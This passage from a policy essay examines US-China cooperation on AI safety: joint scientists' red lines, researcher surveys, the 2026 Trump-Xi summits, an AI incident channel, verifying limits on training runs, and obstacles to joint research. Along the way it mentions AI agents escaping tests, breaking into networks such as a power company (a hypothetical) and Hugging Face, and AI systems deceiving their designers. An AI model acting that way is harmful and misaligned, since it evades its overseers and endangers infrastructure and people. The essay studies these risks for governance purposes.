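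Amodei argues that a country can seek safety agreements with a rival and still deny it chips. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit weapons while remaining rivals, though Amodei doesn't make this comparison himself. But the superpowers were roughly equal when they signed their main treaties, and Amodei wants a deal between unequal partners. IFP suggests using existing talks between the American and Chinese governments to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. This would avoid some of the difficulty, because both governments could begin without settling who is ahead.

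### What scientists from both countries have signed

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on joint statements at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The best known came from Beijing in March 2024. Yao, Zeng, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang signed it, as did Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. It set five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

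- copying or improving itself without people's explicit approval and help, which includes building other systems as capable as itself
- acting to increase its own power and influence unduly
- greatly helping anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
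- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory's 45-degree paper, published nine months later, used essentially the same five. These are demands on developers and governments that the signers had no power to enforce.

The line on cyberattacks covers what a system can do, not only what it has done, so GPT-6.2 Astra probably crossed it in the Zero Energy test, although its safeguards were off and nobody was defending. The line on self-improvement leaves more room for interpretation. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but people still approve the work, so Anthropic could say that it has stayed within the limit. That argument will weaken as approval becomes more of a formality.

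The later statements dealt more with enforcement. In Venice in September 2024, the participants called for emergency preparedness agreements between states, a framework requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, and independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to require safety assurances from frontier developers, including internal checks and outside evaluations before release. They also called for red lines that other countries can verify, an international body to coordinate the work, and investment in systems that are safe by design. In April 2026, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Bengio issued the warning about AI-driven attacks described earlier.

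These statements show that a detailed shared position is possible. But most of the signers are academics, and many of the Western ones are not American. The July letter is also limited, because nearly all of its signers work for four American companies. People who build AI in the two countries have rarely signed the same promises. The main exception is the Seoul commitments of 2024, which Z.ai joined alongside American developers, but those promises came from companies and are weak evidence of what their researchers believe.

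Two broader statements have signers from both countries. In 2023 Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang joined Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis in signing a one-sentence declaration by the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The much more demanding 2025 statement that Zeng and Xue signed called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signers. Chinese and Western scientists have therefore signed a call for stronger limits than any the American companies have proposed.

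### What surveys of researchers can show

Signed statements can't reveal the views of people who didn't sign. A survey could, but none settles how Chinese and American researchers compare today.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace and colleagues, provides the clearest comparison, though its data are ten years old. It reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352, about one in five, replied. The median forecast for when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 28 years among respondents from China and 76 years among those from the United States. In today's public statements, by contrast, the Americans expect powerful AI sooner.

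The result is weaker than it looks because Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they took their first degree, so someone who graduated in China but worked in California counted as Chinese. The survey also predates modern chatbots, and American forecasts have become much shorter since. Still, the result suggests that long timelines are not a lasting feature of Chinese scientific culture.

A larger survey by Grace's group in 2023 drew 2,778 replies from authors at six leading venues. Asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median respondent answered 5 per cent. Another group got a question that specified people's inability to control AI as the cause, and their median answer was 10 per cent. These answers are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than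 a disaster with any cause. Since a change of wording can double the answer, a small difference between two countries would mean little even if everyone answered the same question, and even less if they read it in different languages.

A useful survey would sample people by where they work now, test the translation, promise anonymity and ask separately about timing, danger and slowing down. The questions need to be separate because people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do about it.

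### Belief, permission and gain

Some of the apparent difference between the countries may come from what people can safely say. Chinese researchers have to consider the Party's position, and a call to slow down conflicts with the state's plan to spread AI through the economy. American researchers can contradict their government openly, as Coxon did, but their employers may also limit what they say. Nearly a quarter of the July signers on the first day withheld their names. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so employees there knew the boss approved, and their higher rate of signing may reflect that approval as well as stronger fear. Gao's remarks in Hong Kong may also have been shaped by what was safe to say.

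American companies face legal limits too. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because they are legally difficult, and several signers mentioned antitrust rules, which limit agreements between competitors. American executives therefore have a legal reason to ask Washington for action, regardless of how frightened they are.

Both sides can also gain from what they say. Rules that slow everyone would protect Anthropic's position at the front, and a reputation for caution attracts employees. Amodei says openly that he asks recruits to tell rival employers which safety practices persuaded them. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after the summer's incidents, but Fortune (2026) reported in September that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. Chinese developers, who are behind, benefit if they dismiss American warnings and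 use the time to catch up. Chinese safety institutes benefit if warnings bring them money and a place at international meetings. Sacks comes from venture capital, which does better when small companies face few rules.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. Staff who told Axios that their company's best models were too dangerous to release were arguing against a product their income depends on. Zeng and Xue asked for a prohibition that Beijing has not endorsed. The two groups work under different governments and have different things to lose, so shared self-interest is unlikely to explain why they agree about loss of control.

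Timing is harder to judge this way. An American executive who says powerful AI is close makes the company look valuable, while a Chinese official who says it is distant avoids a conflict with the plan for growth. Incentives could therefore exaggerate the difference on timing, the widest in the table, more easily than any other.

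## What have the two governments agreed to do?

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says their leaders also agree that people should stay involved in military decisions. The two countries have not agreed to slow AI development. The agreements came out of three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026, and the two governments described the results differently each time.

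### Beijing in May

After Trump's visit to Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had decided to start a government-level dialogue on AI. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC relayed the announcement and noted that the White House had not confirmed it. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, beef exports and new boards for trade and investment, but doesn't mention AI. Trump did tell Fox News that he and Xi had talked about it. Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails. When Wired's article appeared in June, official cooperation consisted only of a plan to talk, and in late July the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, according to Quartz (2026).

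The two governments had last held official AI talks in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department and treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing seemed to see it more as a way of steadying the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks. China suspended those climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. If Beijing still sees AI talks as a way of steadying the relationship, a quarrel about something else could end them.

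This time the trade negotiators are in charge. They meet often, which helps, but according to Fudan University's commentary, the arrangement was likely to shift the talks towards export controls. The arrangement also makes it easier for either side to trade a safety commitment for concessions on tariffs or processors.

### Washington in September

The first AI talks of Trump's presidency took place the weekend before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of trade consultations and calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

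The summit then produced the year's only matching texts from the two governments. In the American version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists this item seventh, uses almost the same wording but calls the technology AI throughout.

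Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. China's own list suggests that it either did not agree to this or does not feel bound by it. The American term also makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are, because neither text limits them to AI far more capable than people.

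An agreement to "exchange views" doesn't oblige either government to change anything. The incident channel is a firmer commitment, but *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, a definition that might exclude a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if an incident put armed forces on alert.

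Both presidents wanted to be seen managing the danger, but only Xi spoke in favour of doing more. He told Trump that the countries could prevent the misuse of AI together, according to China's account of the meeting. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts told the network that new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

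### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent.

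Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The phrase probably refers to an understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day. An agreement on rules for developers would be hard to reconcile with Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting.

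Bessent described the understanding in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would leave smaller strikes to machines. Neither version requires the human to have enough time or information to disagree. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower but much clearer promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new understanding will work.

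Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) presents the AI passage as a proposal from Xi. He said the countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is broader than Bessent's version because it isn't limited to the military, but it doesn't describe what Trump accepted.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Firmest commitment |
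|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No mention of AI in the fact sheet | A government dialogue on AI | To hold talks |
| Washington, September | A "super intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel | To set up the channel and meet again by the end of November |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions | Xi's call to coordinate on security and keep AI under human control | A spoken understanding, known mainly from Bessent |

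AsiaOne's report doesn't mention whether the exchange promised for November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel could help

Technical failures in AI could turn into international crises, as Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the English version of an essay by the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian. A government that distrusts its rival may have little time to tell a malfunction from an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a Chinese power company and blacks out a city. A working channel would help as follows:

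1. The power company traces the intrusion to American servers and tells Chinese officials, who can't yet tell whether it is deliberate.
2. The American company discovers that its agent has escaped and informs Washington.
3. Washington tells Beijing which servers the agent is using, how it got in and when the company will shut it down.
4. Chinese engineers check those details against their own records, block the servers and see whether the attack stops on time.
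5. If everything matches, China's leaders have a reason to delay retaliation while they investigate.

The fourth step matters most, because a government that had launched the attack would also call it an accident. In an invented example, Chinese officials initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. They expect Washington to claim an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents, but also in half of deliberate attacks. The claim alone then lowers their estimate only to 27 per cent. If the message also contains the details needed to defeat the intrusion, which they think a deliberate attacker would reveal only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on what an alert must contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements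 didn't even cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The second step is likely to be the slowest. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models only after the victim had disclosed it, and Anthropic missed one of its own cases for months. A government can't report an accident that the company responsible hasn't noticed, so the channel needs domestic rules requiring companies to look for such incidents and report them quickly. Xiao describes a related problem she calls the "expertise-authority gap," in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI but governments have the authority to manage a crisis. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

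A call between the two governments also helps only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. Both sides also have reasons not to report that an AI model has escaped, since doing so would reveal what the model can do and how poorly its developer contained it.

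The channel would be least useful when neither government controls the system. If criminals ran a downloaded Chinese model on servers in a third country, Beijing might not know about the attack and couldn't switch it off. It could honestly deny responsibility, but would have few details to prove it. The channel also can't prevent the original accident or undo the damage, but it reduces the chance that a blackout leads to a war, which makes it well worth its small cost.

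### Why slowing down together is harder

Even a single warning between the two countries is useful. A joint slowdown, however, works only while each country believes the other is keeping to it, and training runs are easier to hide than weapons.

Very large runs leave signs that can be detected. If the countries banned runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a developer would need about 29,000 chips to break the ban within 100 days, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. That many chips fill a large data centre and draw tens of megawatts, so satellites and electricity records could help inspectors find the site.

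Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same processors can train a model, serve customers or run agents that do AI research. A ban on large training runs would not restrict this automated research, which the signers of July's "Pacing the Frontier" letter most wanted a way to slow.

Developers could keep sealed records of their computing work and let inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of it. If 5 per cent of the pieces at a site broke the rules, 50 random checks would catch at least one about 92 per cent of the time. But such checks cover only the sites a country declares. American inspectors who counted Nvidia's sales to China would miss smuggled chips and chips made by Huawei, and inspectors who counted every chip in China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China would have the same difficulty with American companies' foreign data centres.

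The limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, after two years a cheater could reach the forbidden level with about 7,000 of the same chips. Thorough inspection would also expose the methods companies most want to protect. Anthropic would be far more reluctant to show Chinese inspectors what it let METR see in confidence.

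Verification is still possible. Inspectors only need to catch enough violations to make cheating too risky, and a slowdown of a few months needs less assurance than a permanent ban. The Institute for Progress's proposal to start preparing verification methods now is sensible, because trials at a few volunteer data centres would show how much secret information inspectors need, without committing either country to a slowdown.

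A ban on training doesn't affect copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If such a model were good enough at AI research, people in any country could use it to continue the work the agreement was meant to slow. The governments would therefore have to agree on release limits before such a model came out. A developer that expected a ban might rush to release its model first.

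Such limits would hurt China more than the United States, since Beijing is using open-source AI to court the rest of the world, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. American companies keep most of their best models closed, so they would give up less. A fair deal might have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips, and having trade negotiators run the talks could help with that.

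For now the question is mostly theoretical, since Beijing publicly rejected September's American calls for a slowdown and Trump opposes new guardrails.

### What stands in the way of joint safety research

Researchers could work together on safety without any agreement about speed. The two countries' scientists already agree on a lot, and Xiao, a scholar at a Chinese university, thinks the main obstacles are political. She largely blames Washington, but she also criticises Beijing for never publishing a clear agenda of its own.

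Export controls limit what researchers can share. Under rules like June's order on Anthropic's models, a Chinese scientist could not help test an American model without permission. China now has AI export controls too. In September Xiao advised both governments not to announce new restrictions just before a round of talks. The American chip rules of 16 November came three days before the Shenzhen summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the rules to test the countries' improved relations.

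American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, which means training new models on their outputs. Bessent suggested sanctions in response, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. The dispute makes safety testing harder. To find out whether a model deceives people, outside testers need to question it thousands of times and, ideally, read its reasoning, but the same transcripts would be excellent training material for a rival. An American company could let Chinese scientists run tests on the company's computers and take away only the results, but it would have to trust them on its premises.

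The distrust is worst over hacking, although researchers in both countries worry about it. Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that America's best defence was its technological lead. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Sharing software flaws would protect both countries, but each government also has hackers who can exploit a flaw until someone repairs it. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and many American security specialists suspect that its intelligence services use the reports. An American laboratory that sends a flaw to a Chinese partner therefore has to consider that those services may see it too.

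Xiao writes that researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that they worry joining a technical discussion could make later travel harder. She recommends meeting online or in third countries.

### Would cooperation help the rival catch up?

The more basic objection is that good safety research often makes AI more useful. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as safety work, and also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted. A reliable way to keep an agent on task would be worth a lot of money to any company that sells agents. Tests can leak knowledge too, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network is close to instructions for doing it. Someone who thinks a long American lead makes the world safer will see every such leak as harmful, and the 2013 race model supports that view as long as hostility doesn't fall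 in return.

The usual reply is that some safety knowledge does much more to prevent accidents than to improve a rival's models. For example, in the early 1960s American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. A lock made an accidental Soviet launch against America less likely without making the warhead more powerful.

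Several kinds of AI knowledge are like the lock. A report that an agent escaped because a partner had left an internet connection open helps every laboratory check its own connections without showing anyone how to train a stronger model. The same is true of common definitions of an incident, and of the general design of a test if each side keeps its questions secret, which also stops developers from training their models to pass. Xiao's proposals include voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities and agreed categories of infrastructure to protect, neither of which requires anyone to reveal how a model works.

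Methods for training an AI to behave well are harder to classify, because they may also improve its abilities. The most detailed results on hacking and biological weapons are harder to classify too. A laboratory could reasonably withhold both and still share the rest. The objection therefore justifies choosing topics carefully rather than refusing to cooperate at all, particularly since Chinese developers reportedly expect to copy American safety methods anyway. If they will run powerful models within months of the Americans, the United States benefits when those models are better contained.
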